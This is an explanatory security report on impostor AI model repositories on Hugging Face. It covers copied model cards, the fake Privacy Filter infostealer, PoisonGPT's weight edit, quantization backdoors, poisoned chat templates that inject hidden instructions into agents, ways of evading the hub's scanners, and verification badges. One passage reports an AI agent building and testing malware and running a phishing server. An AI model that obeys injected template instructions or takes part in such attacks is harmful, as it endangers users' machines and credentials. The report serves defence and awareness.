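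A tester's upload can also harm people who load it. Wood set up his program to check where a request came from and to leave computers outside the target company alone, but the code in alshaya/mobilenet, as Protect AI describes it, sent off the environment variables of any user who loaded the file. Those users would have to replace their passwords and keys even if the server belonged to a bounty hunter.

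## Copied model cards and self-declared metadata

An impersonator with a plausible account name still needs a model page that looks like the lab's own. This takes little work on Hugging Face, because much of the page comes from one text file, README.md, which the uploader writes. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes two parts to this file. The header gives facts about the model in a fixed format, such as its licence and training data, and the text below it is the description that visitors read, with its headings, tables and pictures. An attacker who copies README.md from a lab's repository gets both.

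### Who supplies what a visitor reads

The uploader supplies most of the items on a model page, including several that look like labels from the hub:

| What the visitor sees | Who supplies it | What Hugging Face does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Account name | Whoever registered the account | Lets only people with write access publish under it |
| Description, logo and pictures | Uploader | Displays them |
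| Licence | Uploader | Displays it and lets users filter models by it |
| Tags | Mostly the uploader | Displays them below the model's name and adds a few automatically |
| Training datasets | Uploader | Names them on the page and links to any that are on the hub |
| Paper link | Uploader | Turns it into a tag that leads to the paper |
| Base model | Uploader | Displays it and lets users look up models by it |
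| Benchmark scores | Uploader or another user | Displays them, some with a "verified" badge |
| List of files | Uploader, by choosing the files | Shows their names and sizes |

Hugging Face's documentation mentions no check on whether the licence, training data or base model listed in a model card's header is true. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* gives the example of camembert-base, which the hub "identifies" from its header as a French model with an MIT licence, trained on a dataset called Oscar. The hub would presumably do the same with a made-up header.

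The checks mentioned in the documentation concern the metadata's format. For example, the hub's editing tool makes sure that a model's task label is valid, but uploaders can add any tag they like.

The hub takes some details from other files, such as the task of a Transformers model, which it infers from the configuration file unless the header overrides it. The uploader supplies the configuration file too. A page can also describe a model that isn't in the repository. Antipov reports that the fake Qwen2 repository MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny contained no model.

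A fake model whose card keeps the impersonated lab's paper link can appear in the same list as the lab's own models. When a card links to a paper on arXiv, a site where researchers post their work, the hub creates a tag for that paper. Visitors can click the tag to find other models that cite it.

A benchmark table in a model's description is ordinary text, so the uploader can type any numbers into it. Hugging Face also has a structured format for scores, still in development, and its *Evaluation Results* says that an entry needs only a benchmark name and a number. The hub then shows the score on the model's page and on the benchmark's leaderboard. It adds a "verified" badge only if the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with a particular testing program. An impersonator would need a working model to earn that badge for a good score, but could meet that requirement by uploading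 the lab's real weights alongside a malicious script.

### Declaring an official model as the base

An uploader can use a header field called base_model to name the model that theirs derives from. The hub displays the named model on the page and infers how the new one relates to it, such as whether it is a fine-tune or a quantized copy. The hub also uses this field to let users look up a model's derivatives, so a copy that declares an official model as its base will appear among them. The documentation doesn't mention any approval from the official model's owner.

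Hugging Face encourages uploaders to fill in the base model field. In *Add base model metadata*, staff member davanstrien suggested adding it to one model's card to help people discover fine-tunes and quantized versions. The field also makes a malicious model easier to discover when an attacker lists it as a quantized version.

The base-model field is less useful to an impostor that claims to be the official release. If Open-OSS had declared openai/privacy-filter as the base of its fake Privacy Filter, the page would have displayed the real model's address. Leaving the field empty is safer and doesn't look odd. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) call the field "optional and unverified" and cite a finding that more than 60 percent of models on the hub document no parent.

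Publishers also make false claims about a model's origins without impersonating anyone. In June 2024, outsiders showed that a project called Llama3-V had copied much of its model from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Three months later, users compared the weights of Reflection-70B, which its publisher had marketed as a breakthrough fine-tune, and found that they did not support the publisher's claims. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that such investigations happen only when someone with the right skills spends a weekend on one.

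Their tool, modelDNA, automates the comparison by reading a sample of a model's weights, usually 100 to 300 MB, and checking it against samples from 37 well-known base models. In a test of 15 models against eight possible parents, it found the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one and reported no false matches in the other 107 pairings. The tool can expose a false entry in the base_model field, but it can't show who uploaded the files, because an exact copy of a lab's weights has the same ancestry whoever uploads it.

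### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information in text, such as names, addresses and passwords, so that a program can mask it. In an example from OpenAI (2026), labels replace the name and address in "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St." The model is small enough to run on a laptop, so confidential text never has to leave the user's machine. Many of the people who wanted it probably worked with sensitive data, which would have made them attractive targets.

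In early May, a copy of an OpenAI model's page appeared at Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer, the security company that uncovered it, found that the attacker had copied OpenAI's card almost word for word and kept the link to OpenAI's PDF about the model. The one difference was that the copied card told users to download the whole repository and run a supplied script, start.bat on Windows or loader.py on Linux and macOS. Within 18 hours the repository was first on the hub's trending list, with download and like counts that the attacker had almost certainly inflated.

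On Windows, the script led to an infostealer, a program that steals passwords and other private data. HiddenLayer describes six stages, beginning with the copied page used to persuade people to run the script. The script displays fake training output, then fetches a command from a public text-sharing site. The command runs in a hidden window and downloads a second script. That script requests administrator rights, sets Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore the next download, and starts the infostealer through a scheduled task disguised as a browser update. The infostealer collects saved passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets, Discord data and screenshots and sends them to the attacker.

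Because the command sat on another website, the attacker could replace it without changing the repository. A user who had pinned a commit hash would have kept the same loader.py but could still have received a new malicious program. The attack also left little behind, since the second script deleted its scheduled task after a couple of seconds and the infostealer did not install itself to survive a restart. On Linux and macOS, the hidden command failed without an error message.

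HiddenLayer found the repository on the afternoon of 7 May and published a warning while it was still among the top trending ones. By 4:14 a.m. Pacific time the next day, the company had updated its report to say that Hugging Face had removed the repository.

The advice to victims also became stricter. The HiddenLayer warning of 7 May recommended changing passwords and running a full antivirus scan. The updated report told anyone who had run the script on Windows to wipe the machine before logging in to anything from it. Changing a password may not be enough, because a thief with a stolen login cookie can sometimes get into an account without the password or second login step.

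### The anthfu repositories

HiddenLayer then found six repositories with nearly the same script under another account, anthfu, which had uploaded them all on 24 April. Both versions of the script fetched their command from the same address, and some of the suspicious accounts that had liked the fake Privacy Filter also followed anthfu. This is fairly strong evidence that one group ran both accounts.

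The six repositories took their names from models in demand, but most of them used a different disguise from the fake Privacy Filter. Only DeepSeek-V4-Pro sounds like a lab's official release. The other five sound like the work of hobbyists:

- Bonsai-8B-gguf
- Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-APEX-GGUF
- Qwopus-GLM-18B-Merged-GGUF
- Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled-GGUF
- supergemma4-26b-uncensored-gguf-v2

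The fourth name suggests a Qwen model trained on answers from Anthropic's Claude, and the last suggests a version of Google's Gemma 4 with its refusals removed. Models like these often come from little-known accounts, so the name "anthfu" would not have looked unusual.

### A possible link to an npm campaign

HiddenLayer also noticed a connection to an earlier attack on npm. On 26 April, the server behind the fake Privacy Filter's second script was distributing a different malicious program, which contacted a control server that the npm attackers had used.

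*Sober Up! npm Typosquat Delivers Winos4.0 Implant via Multi-Stage PowerShell Dropper*, written by Rizzo for the security company Panther, describes the npm attack. A package named trevlo posed as the popular web framework Express.js and installed Winos4.0, which gives an attacker remote control of a Windows machine. The package had 866 downloads in a month. Installing trevlo was enough to start the attack, because npm packages can run a script during installation. Downloading a model's files does not normally run anything, so the attackers behind the fake Privacy Filter had to use its model card to persuade users to run its script themselves.

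HiddenLayer calls the campaigns "possibly linked" and "likely part of a broader supply chain operation" against open-source software. The evidence supports only the first, weaker claim. A shared server suggests some connection, but two groups could have bought services from the same supplier.

The Hacker News (2026) states that researchers attribute Winos4.0, which it also calls ValleyRAT, exclusively to a Chinese hacking group known as Silver Fox. Rizzo warns against identifying an attacker from the use of Winos4.0 alone. Earlier attacks with it did point to Chinese groups, but the program is publicly available. Nobody has publicly established who ran the fake Privacy Filter, which delivered a program other than Winos4.0.

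### Why a copied card persuades

Almost everything on the fake page was true because the attacker had copied OpenAI's text. OpenAI had released a model called Privacy Filter, the description fitted it, and the PDF link led to a real OpenAI document about it. To a suspicious visitor, each matching detail would have seemed to confirm that the page was genuine.

Such matches confirm that the description fits a real model, but not that the files on the page are that model or that the lab uploaded them. Anyone can link to OpenAI's website, so a repository's link to it isn't evidence that OpenAI published the repository. A link from the lab's website to the repository is much better evidence, and OpenAI included one in its announcement of Privacy Filter.

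Probability theory makes the same point. By Bayes' rule, a detail on the page changes the odds that the page is genuine as follows:

odds after seeing the detail = odds before × (share of genuine pages with the detail ÷ share of fake pages with it)

To take hypothetical numbers, if 95 percent of genuine pages and 95 percent of copied pages link to the lab's own documents, the link doesn't change the odds that a page is genuine. But if one genuine page in 1,000 tells users to run a start script, compared with one fake page in two, that instruction is 500 times as common on fake pages and should outweigh many accurate details. A visitor should therefore look for what a copier would have had to change.

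A model card, then, is evidence only that someone with write access to the account chose to put that text there.

Good documentation can make impersonation more convincing, because an impostor can copy it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67.04 percent of models on Hugging Face had a card, and that half of those cards were no longer than 2,073 characters. OpenAI's card for Privacy Filter is about five times that length, so the attacker who copied it got a page that looked more professional than most legitimate ones.

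### What a careful reader could have noticed

The account name was the clearest clue for anyone who knew that OpenAI publishes under "openai". Others could have found the right page through OpenAI's announcement.

The PDF that made the fake page look official has a getting-started section that contradicts the page. It gives instructions for using Privacy Filter with opf, a command-line tool from OpenAI, and these do not include start.bat or loader.py. A visitor would have had to read as far as page 8 to notice the difference, and even then it might not have seemed alarming, since the official instructions also involve running a program.

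Comparing the lists of files was quicker. OpenAI's genuine repository contains Safetensors weights, configuration files, a signature file and versions of the model for other software. It has no Windows batch file or Python script, because the standard Transformers library can load the model without them. Python files alone would not have proved anything, since some reputable models come with their own code. A batch file is harder to explain, because it is a list of Windows commands and plays no part in loading weights.

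Reading loader.py would have helped a programmer, though the attacker had disguised the harmful code. heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* notes that the script began with legitimate-looking code and called the harmful function only at the end. The function's name suggested that it checked the downloaded files for errors, but it switched off a security check on web connections and decoded a hidden address, neither of which is needed to load a model from disk. A user who couldn't read Python could still have compared the two repositories' lists of files.

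## What impostor repositories contain

The fake Privacy Filter depended on a script that users had to run themselves. In other impostor repositories, the harmful part is in the model's weights, in code that runs while the model loads, or in the chat template. Some contain no working model. The location of the harmful part affects who gets hurt and how likely anyone is to notice.

### PoisonGPT and altered weights

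Huynh and Hardouin made PoisonGPT to show what an impostor could do with the weights alone. They imagine a school choosing GPT-J-6B for a history chatbot after hearing good things about it. A student asks who first set foot on the moon and gets a false answer. The model answers the next question correctly, so the school has little reason to suspect it.

To make it, they downloaded the real GPT-J-6B and edited one fact with an algorithm called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They gave the algorithm the phrase "The first man who landed on the moon was" and a new ending, "Yuri Gagarin", the first person in space.

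A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains several matrices, which are large grids of weights. ROME treats one of these matrices as a kind of lookup table. The matrix W takes in a list of numbers that represents a subject, called the key k, and multiplies it to give another list, the value v, that represents what the model has learned about that subject. ROME works out which value v* would lead the model to write "Yuri Gagarin", and then changes the matrix:

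W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)uᵀ

Here k* is the key for the first man on the moon, Wk* is the value the original matrix gives for it, and the term in brackets, v* − Wk*, is the correction. The list u controls how much of the correction each key receives. ROME scales u so that uᵀk* = 1, so the edited matrix gives W′k* = Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*, which is the false answer. For any other key k, the value shifts by the correction times uᵀk, and ROME chooses u to keep uᵀk small for the keys that ordinary text produces. "Rank one" means that every column of the added matrix is a multiple of the correction.

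In a toy version, each list has only two numbers. The key for "first man on the moon" is (1, 0), and the key for "first man in space" is (0, 1). As values, (1, 0) stands for Armstrong and (0, 1) for Gagarin. A matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) then returns the correct value for both keys. The correction for the moon question is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and u = (1, 0) applies it to that key alone. The edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1) and returns Gagarin for both keys, which is now wrong for the moon question but still right for the space question.

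Real keys overlap more than these do, so an edit can also change the model's answers to related questions. But the edit alters only one matrix, which holds about 1 percent of the weights in GPT-J-6B.

Huynh and Hardouin then compared the two models on ToxiGen, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell hateful statements about minority groups from harmless ones. The models' accuracy differed by 0.1 percentage points. They conclude that evaluation can hardly detect ROME's changes, but one toxicity benchmark is weak evidence for that. A single question about the moon landing would have exposed the edit, but ToxiGen contains no questions about astronauts. The result shows only that the edit did not do the kind of general damage that would lower accuracy on ToxiGen.

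A tester can't easily know which question to ask, because an attacker can choose any fact and nobody can test them all. Huynh and Hardouin also point out that a hub would struggle to set a pass mark that keeps out malicious models and lets in safe ones. Honest fine-tuning can easily move a score by more than 0.1 points.

By their own account, Hugging Face disabled the EleuterAI repository because they had publicly admitted that the model was malicious, so the removal isn't evidence that the hub could have found the edit. (Their article also advertises AICert, a tool Mithril Security was building to prove where a model came from.)

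Later research has made altered weights harder to test for. *Mind the Gap* describes an attack that exploits quantization, which rounds numbers so that many slightly different weights end up as the same stored value. An attacker can use this to train a model that behaves well when tested at full precision but badly once someone converts it to a quantized GGUF file. The attack worked on three popular models and nine GGUF quantization types. The difference in behaviour between the full-precision and quantized versions was 88.7 percent for writing insecure code, 85.0 percent for inserting content of the attacker's choice and 30.1 percent for refusing harmless requests.

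An impersonator could also put altered weights into a lab's real repository. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes HiddenLayer's demonstration of a way to mimic the bot that converts models on Hugging Face to Safetensors. An attacker posing as the bot could propose changes to any repository whose owner trusts it, and replace the model that way. Users would then download the altered weights from the correct address.

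### Code that runs when the model loads

The cryptocurrency miners disguised as Qwen2 began to appear in September 2026. Antipov, reporting Pluto Security's research, counts 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts. The attacker targeted people who use Xinference and GPUStack to run models on their own servers with graphics cards, because such machines are good at mining. The disguise as a small test model probably helped the attacker, since people use these models to check that a server works and don't expect much from the answers.

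If a user had switched on trust_remote_code, the repository's Python code ran before the library loaded any weights, so the attack needed no software flaw. In the most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, the code installed a miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever someone stopped it. It also deleted rival miners. Some versions opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine through which the attacker can enter commands. A later version could break out of a container, the isolated environment in which many servers run software, and take over the host machine.

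Pluto discovered the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. After complaints, Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the connected accounts, but this is a slow remedy because an attacker can register new ones for free. A few days later, 19 more repositories appeared. The total of 31 may include them. At the end of October, Hugging Face had blocked qwen2-tiny, but a copy from an account called htt0118 was still available.

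The mining activity is better evidence of real victims than the download count. Pluto estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000 in a cryptocurrency called Pearl. It also saw nine machines, apparently from one computing cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had stepped in. Pluto attributes the campaign to an unidentified Chinese-speaking attacker who wanted money, based on comments in the code, control servers at Alibaba Cloud and the hours of activity.

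Leaving trust_remote_code off would have blocked this route, but it was not a complete defence in 2026 because older versions of Transformers had a configuration-file flaw, which Pluto also disclosed. According to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026), the flaw affected even organizations that had followed Hugging Face's security guidance.

JFrog uncovered a fake Llama model on 24 November 2026. According to ThreatRoundup, JFrog has high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent for attacking computer systems, built, uploaded and tested the model while running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

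The repository, llama-3.2-1b-tuned, could start its credential-stealing program in three ways: Python code that needed trust_remote_code, two pickle files containing the same program, and a chat template that tried to break out of the restricted engine that runs it. Recent versions of PyTorch block those pickles by default and Transformers blocks the template attack, but some servers run templates without that protection. The program collected passwords and access tokens from the machine and uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, a connection that looks normal on a server that constantly downloads models.

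Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent ran a test that set off the program on the machine that had made it. The program published the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list, from which JFrog learned that the agent was also running a phishing server. The account then uploaded nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how one loading program handled them, followed by a second fake, mistral-7b-utterance. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Although the episode was clumsy, the agent took only hours to produce a second version that drew no warning from the hub.

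An attacker can also use the name of a model that has not been released yet. Peles's *Malicious DeepSeek‑R2 PyTorch Model Discovered Hosting XMRig Miner* describes a fake that JFrog found at dtonala/DeepSeek-R2, which delivered a cryptocurrency miner to people eager for the successor to DeepSeek-R1. There was no finished official release, so users had no genuine page to compare it with. The file format was a clue, since the fake used PyTorch and DeepSeek publishes its models as Safetensors.

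### Altered chat templates

The five GGUF models that Düzgün found for the project Malspark in November 2026 came from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid. All five had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, terms for models altered to refuse fewer requests. Users of such models expect the weights to differ from the lab's, so a mismatch with the official files would not have alarmed them.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that Mir2k, a new account, created 14 repositories on 22 November. Over the next two days it filled two of them, one with a version of Qwen3.5-9B and the other with a model called Inkling-2-Mini. Each file had a Windows program stored after the weights, but the chat templates were clean in those first days.

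On 26 November the account replaced both templates, adding a hidden message in French that told the model to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command-line tool. If a user copied and ran the command, it extracted the program from the model file and started it. Later that day the account changed the templates again so that the command searched the user's whole profile for the model, instead of one fixed download folder.

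The program, which Düzgün calls ollie, gives the attacker remote control of the machine. According to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026), it also reads saved passwords from three browsers, targets two cryptocurrency wallets, records keystrokes and the webcam, and mines the currency Monero when the computer is idle. It can't read passwords that Chrome protects with its newer encryption. It also marks itself as a critical Windows process, so ending it crashes the computer.

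The three timdedid models targeted AI agents, programs in which a language model can run commands by itself. Whenever a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. The three files were identical copies of a small Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, although one repository had "qwen3.8" in its name.

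Reports differ on whether Hugging Face had removed these models because they describe different days. Düzgün wrote on 27 November that all five were online. Faisal reported a day later that the hub had disabled them, and on 29 November Cornelißen queried Hugging Face's API and found all five disabled. One copy was still available that day on Ollama, another model-sharing service, where its page showed 173 downloads. Its fingerprint matched that of the malicious file. The removals also did not delete copies that users had already downloaded.

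Researchers had predicted the template attack. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described it in July 2025, and Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) later tested it on 18 models and four programs for running them. In their version, an attacker takes a legitimate GGUF model, changes only the template and uploads the result to a hub. The model behaves normally until a message contains a trigger phrase. The effect is much like that of backdoored weights, but the attacker doesn't have to train the model or edit its weights.

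A poisoned template is far easier to recognise than a poisoned weight matrix because it is readable text. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* argues that anyone who reads a template can spot the added conditions. Most users don't read templates, though, and the company's 2025 article warns that an attacker can make a repository display a clean template online while the download contains a different one. Checking for poisoning therefore means reading the template inside the downloaded file.

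### Repositories with no working model

Several impostor repositories contained no model. MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny held a miner instead, and mistral-7b-utterance had no weights. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes another, LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model, which was a 10.2 KB pickle that connected the victim's machine to a rented server in Singapore. The smallest real Qwen2 model has about half a billion weights and takes up roughly 1 GB, around 100,000 times as much as the pickle. The file size was enough to tell that the repository held no language model.

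An attacker loses little by leaving the weights out. The malicious code runs first, so the theft or installation may be complete by the time the library fails to load the weights. The user then sees an error much like one caused by a broken upload. A few kilobytes also upload quickly, so the attacker can replace a blocked repository with almost no effort.

Mir2k's other 12 repositories were empty. They were named after models that people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B. The account's owner may have planned to fill them when the real models came out and interest was highest. Until then, they contained nothing that a scanner could flag.

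### How the hub's scanners fared

Hugging Face's scanners, which include ones from Protect AI and JFrog, have a poor record in these cases:

| Repository | Harmful part | What the scanners reported |
|---|---|---|
| LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model | Pickle | "No issue", or still waiting to run after three days |
| MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny | Python code | No threat |
| mistral-7b-utterance | Python code | No warning |
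| Mir2k's two models | Chat template and a program after the weights | No alert from antivirus or pickle scanners |

Scanners missed the Qwen2 fakes and mistral-7b-utterance for different reasons. The Protect AI and JFrog scanners looked for known malware and dangerous file formats in the Qwen2 fakes, and according to Antipov they did not recognise the harmful behaviour of the Python code. Legitimate code also installs software and starts processes. The pickle scan did not catch mistral-7b-utterance because that repository contained no pickle file.

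File size may have helped Mir2k avoid Hugging Face's virus scan, which Cornelißen notes covers only files smaller than 2 GB, according to the hub's documentation. The fake Qwen3.5 model probably exceeded that limit, since a model with nine billion weights needs about 4.5 GB even at four bits per weight. To evade other scanners, the attacker added half a megabyte of filler after the program in one file, which defeats a check of the last few kilobytes, and used compression in the other to remove the patterns by which antivirus software recognises a Windows program.

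Malicious files sometimes get through even in the pickle format, which Hugging Face has scanned for years. heise online's *Hugging Face: Malicious ML models uncovered on development platform* describes two malicious pickle models that the security company ReversingLabs found and Hugging Face had not flagged. The one ReversingLabs examined looked like a test of a new technique, which suggests that someone was working out how to get past the scan.

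These failures show that "No issue" on a file list is weak evidence of safety, particularly for a repository with its own Python code. They don't show how often scanners miss malware, because security companies write about the malware that scanners missed and seldom about the uploads they caught.

### Malware and altered weights in real cases

Only two of the main cases imitated a particular lab. The others borrowed the name of a model and left the account name unrelated:

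| Case | Whose name it used | What it delivered |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT | EleutherAI's account name, with a letter missing | A false answer, as a demonstration |
| Fake Privacy Filter | An account name suggesting OpenAI, with OpenAI's model card | A password-stealing program |
| Qwen2 fakes found by Pluto | The model's name | Miners and remote access |
| Fake Llama and Mistral models | The models' names | A credential-stealing program |
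| lqc_model | The model's name | Remote access |
| Mir2k | Names of models in "abliterated" and "uncensored" versions | Remote access, password theft and mining |
| timdedid | Names of "uncensored" Qwen models | A script that nobody has recovered |

Mir2k and timdedid are borderline impostors because their pages offered unofficial versions. A user who knew that Mir2k was not Alibaba could still have wanted the model, so checking the account name against the lab's would not have protected that user. The same check would have helped against the Qwen2 fakes, at least for anyone who knew that Alibaba publishes under "Qwen".

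All the apparently criminal cases relied on ordinary malware or on commands that download more code, not on backdoored weights. The one impostor with altered weights was a public demonstration by a company. Criminals have good reasons to prefer malware. A cryptocurrency miner starts earning within minutes on any suitable machine, and stolen passwords are easy to sell. Backdoored weights are useful only if the victim uses the model for something where a wrong answer benefits the attacker, and they take more skill to make than a Python script.

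Someone who wants to control a model's answers can now do so through the chat template, which is easier to alter than the weights. The Mir2k account made its models begin every reply with the attacker's command by rewriting only a short set of instructions.

The lack of a known criminal case involving a backdoored model is poor evidence that nobody has tried. Malware leaves traces that somebody may notice, such as a busy graphics card, an unknown process or a connection to a strange server. A false answer from a backdoored model looks like an ordinary language model mistake, and a user who notices it will probably assume it is one. If the backdoor responds only to a rare phrase, most users will never trigger it.

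An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. If five criminals had each published a model with backdoored weights, and the public had a 10 percent chance of learning about any one of them, the chance of hearing about none would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. If the chance of learning about each were 90 percent, as it might be for a carelessly written cryptocurrency miner, the chance of hearing about none would be only 1 in 100,000.

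Nobody knows how likely backdoored weights are to be discovered. PoisonGPT is little help in estimating this because its makers announced what they had done.

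## Verification badges and naming rules on Hugging Face and other hubs

Uploaders write most of what visitors read on a model page, but Hugging Face controls the verification badge. It adds the badge to an organization's page after checking that the organization is linked to a web domain, such as openai.com. The badge and its naming rules are Hugging Face's main official defences against impersonation.

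### How an organization gets a badge

To request verification on Hugging Face, an administrator enters the organization's domain name in its settings. At least one member must also have an email address at that domain on their Hugging Face profile. The request shows as "pending verification" until Hugging Face reviews it. In a forum thread started by abdusahmbzuai, a staff member explains that the company does this review by hand.

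Applicants may hear nothing in the meantime. In *Organization domain name denied even though I am from that organization*, an employee of a large research company says that two of its organizations applied for a badge. Hugging Face approved one and rejected the other without sending an email, so the employee found out by chance in the settings. There was no button for applying again, but deleting the domain, saving the page and re-entering the domain sent a new request.

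Hugging Face's documentation is unclear about whether the verified badge requires a paid plan. It mentions the badge under the member-approval setting for the paid Team and Enterprise plans. The entry ends with "This adds a verified badge to your organization page", and "this" could mean either the paid setting or the verified domain.

The badge more likely depends on an organization's domain than on a paid plan. Staff on the forum don't mention a plan when they explain how to get verified. In June 2026 the badge appeared on the page of Martinomics, an organization with one member, no public models and no label for a paid plan. Hugging Face's Python library records an organization's verification and its plan in separate fields, which suggests one does not depend on the other.

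The Martinomics page shows the word "Verified" with the web address martinomics.dev. The only location the documentation mentions for the badge is an organization's own page, so a user who follows a link straight to a model may have to click the account name to look for it.

### What the badge proves

A staff member in abdusahmbzuai's thread writes that the badge shows "that the org is who they claim they are". The check shows only that someone in the organization has an email address at the stated domain and that a reviewer found the application acceptable. This is good evidence of identity for a company that gives such addresses only to its staff, but weaker evidence for a university, where thousands of students may have addresses at the same domain as the official research groups.

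GitHub's *Verifying or approving a domain for your organization* describes a badge for organizations that prove they control a domain by adding a code to its public records. An ordinary employee or student with an email address at the domain usually can't change those records.

The badge also doesn't indicate size or reputation. Martinomics had one while its description was still the hub's placeholder text. Nothing suggests that Martinomics misrepresents itself, but its badge is the same one a famous lab would receive.

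An attacker could buy a domain that resembles a lab's and apply for a badge with an email address at that domain. A reviewer might notice and refuse, but visitors should still check the domain, even when an organization is marked "Verified".

The verification procedure does not cover the organization's files. Siddiq and colleagues point out that if an attacker hijacks a reputable publisher's account, the verified badge may lead users to trust a harmful model. One stolen login can be enough, since Jiang and colleagues found in their 2023 study of Hugging Face that a member with write permission could change any of the organization's models.

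A genuine account may also have no badge. In October 2025, Hugging Face's own organization for staff moderators had no "Verified" label on its page.

### How many organizations have one

Jiang and colleagues collected organizations' pages from the Hugging Face website and found that 199 of 6,243 organizations, or 3.19 percent, had verification badges. They concluded that users could not tell whether the rest were legitimate, which made it easier to pose as a real organization.

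This figure comes from the study's collection of models from August 2022, when the hub was about a fiftieth of its present size. Updating it takes some work because Hugging Face's API has no function for listing every organization. A researcher asked for one in *Empirical Analyses of Organization Data*, a forum thread from July 2025, and another user replied that there didn't seem to be one.

A researcher could estimate the share of organizations with a badge by listing the hub's public models, extracting the account names and checking a random sample of the organizations. If the true share were still around 3 percent, a sample of 1,000 would normally give a figure within about one percentage point. The method would miss organizations without public models, such as squatted names that nobody has used yet.

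The percentage of organizations that are verified is also a poor guide to what most users encounter. Many organizations are student groups or small projects that are unlikely to be impersonated, while a few labs account for a large share of downloads. The share of downloads that come from verified accounts would be a more useful measure.

Some of the largest publishers have lacked a badge too. A September 2024 copy of the page for Qwen, Alibaba's model family, lists 182 models and labels the organization a "company" but not "Verified". In *Request Organization Verification for “Qwen” (Official Alibaba Tongyi Lab LLM Series)*, a public request to Hugging Face, myazid asks for a badge to prevent impersonation and help users find authentic models.

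The request doesn't read like an application from Alibaba, because it still contains instructions to insert the number of downloads "if known" and to confirm a contact address with an official source. No Hugging Face employee was assigned to it. An outsider couldn't have completed the normal procedure, which requires a member of the organization with a matching email address.

The websites in the request may pose a further difficulty, because neither has a domain that neatly matches the account name, which a visitor would hope to see. One, qwenlm.github.io, is on GitHub's domain, and the other, tongyi.aliyun.com, belongs to Alibaba's cloud business. Users can check Qwen's organization page to see whether it has received a badge since the request.

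A missing badge is weak evidence of impersonation when few genuine organizations have badges. Suppose that no impostor has a badge and that 3.19 percent of genuine organizations do. By Bayes' rule, a missing badge then multiplies the odds that an account is genuine by 0.968, which hardly changes them. If 90 percent of the labs that attackers imitate had badges, a missing badge on an account using one of those labs' names would multiply the odds by 0.1. Verifying a few hundred well-known labs would therefore make a missing badge much more informative, even if the overall percentage stayed low.

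### Whether people notice a missing badge

Protect AI argues that it is "trivial to overlook the missing badge". Engineers joined Adrian Wood's squatted organizations, which had no badge, but this was not a controlled test.

Better evidence comes from research on the marks that web browsers use to show who runs a site. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, asked 67 bank customers to do ordinary online banking tasks and removed signs of safety one by one as they logged in. Nobody withheld a password when the signs of an encrypted connection disappeared. When the researchers then removed the picture meant to show customers they had reached the bank's real site, 23 of the 25 people using their own accounts still entered their passwords.

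Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, studied a mark closer to Hugging Face's badge. At the time, a company could buy an Extended Validation certificate after proving its legal identity, and browsers would display its name beside the web address. In a large experiment, Google's Chrome browser stopped showing the name to some users, and most measures of their behaviour did not change. The study's surveys also tested 14 variations of browsers' identity marks and web addresses, and none significantly affected people's understanding of who ran a login page. Chrome moved the company name out of the address bar later that year.

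People choosing a model may behave differently from the bank customers in the 2007 study. Many are programmers, and someone choosing a model for a company's product has more reason to investigate the publisher than a customer paying a bill. But the bank customers had seen the missing picture before, whereas a newcomer to Hugging Face may not know that badges exist. The interviews by Jiang and colleagues also suggest that reputation influences the choice, since participants commonly picked models from leading technology companies. An impostor with a convincing name can exploit that habit without a badge.

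A warning may work better than a badge whose absence users have to notice. In 2018, Chrome began labelling unencrypted pages "Not secure" instead of relying on users to spot a missing padlock. Hugging Face could similarly put a notice on unverified accounts whose names closely resemble a verified lab's.

### What a program can find out

Protect AI also objected that a program fetching a model had no indication of whether the publisher was verified. This was true of an ordinary download, but the information could be obtained by other means, since the same article advertises Protect AI's product Guardian as a way for companies to screen for verified organizations.

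In October 2025 Hugging Face made the check much easier. Version 0.36.0 of its Python library added a function that looks up an organization and returns a field called is_verified:

`get_organization_overview("huggingface").is_verified`

In the release notes' example, the call returns True. A company can now write a program that makes this call and refuses to download a model if it returns False. The normal from_pretrained call doesn't do this check, so the function only helps people who know about it and add it to their own code.

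Some programs access the hub through third-party clients. Version 0.2.0 of one such client, HfHub, stores an organization's name, picture and number of models, but has no field for verification.

A more important limitation of the official function is that, in Hugging Face's example, the result includes the organization's full name, description and number of followers but not the domain that staff checked. The result therefore shows that the organization is verified but not who owns it. A rule that accepted verified organizations and no others would treat Martinomics the same as a leading lab. It would also have rejected Qwen's official models in September 2024.

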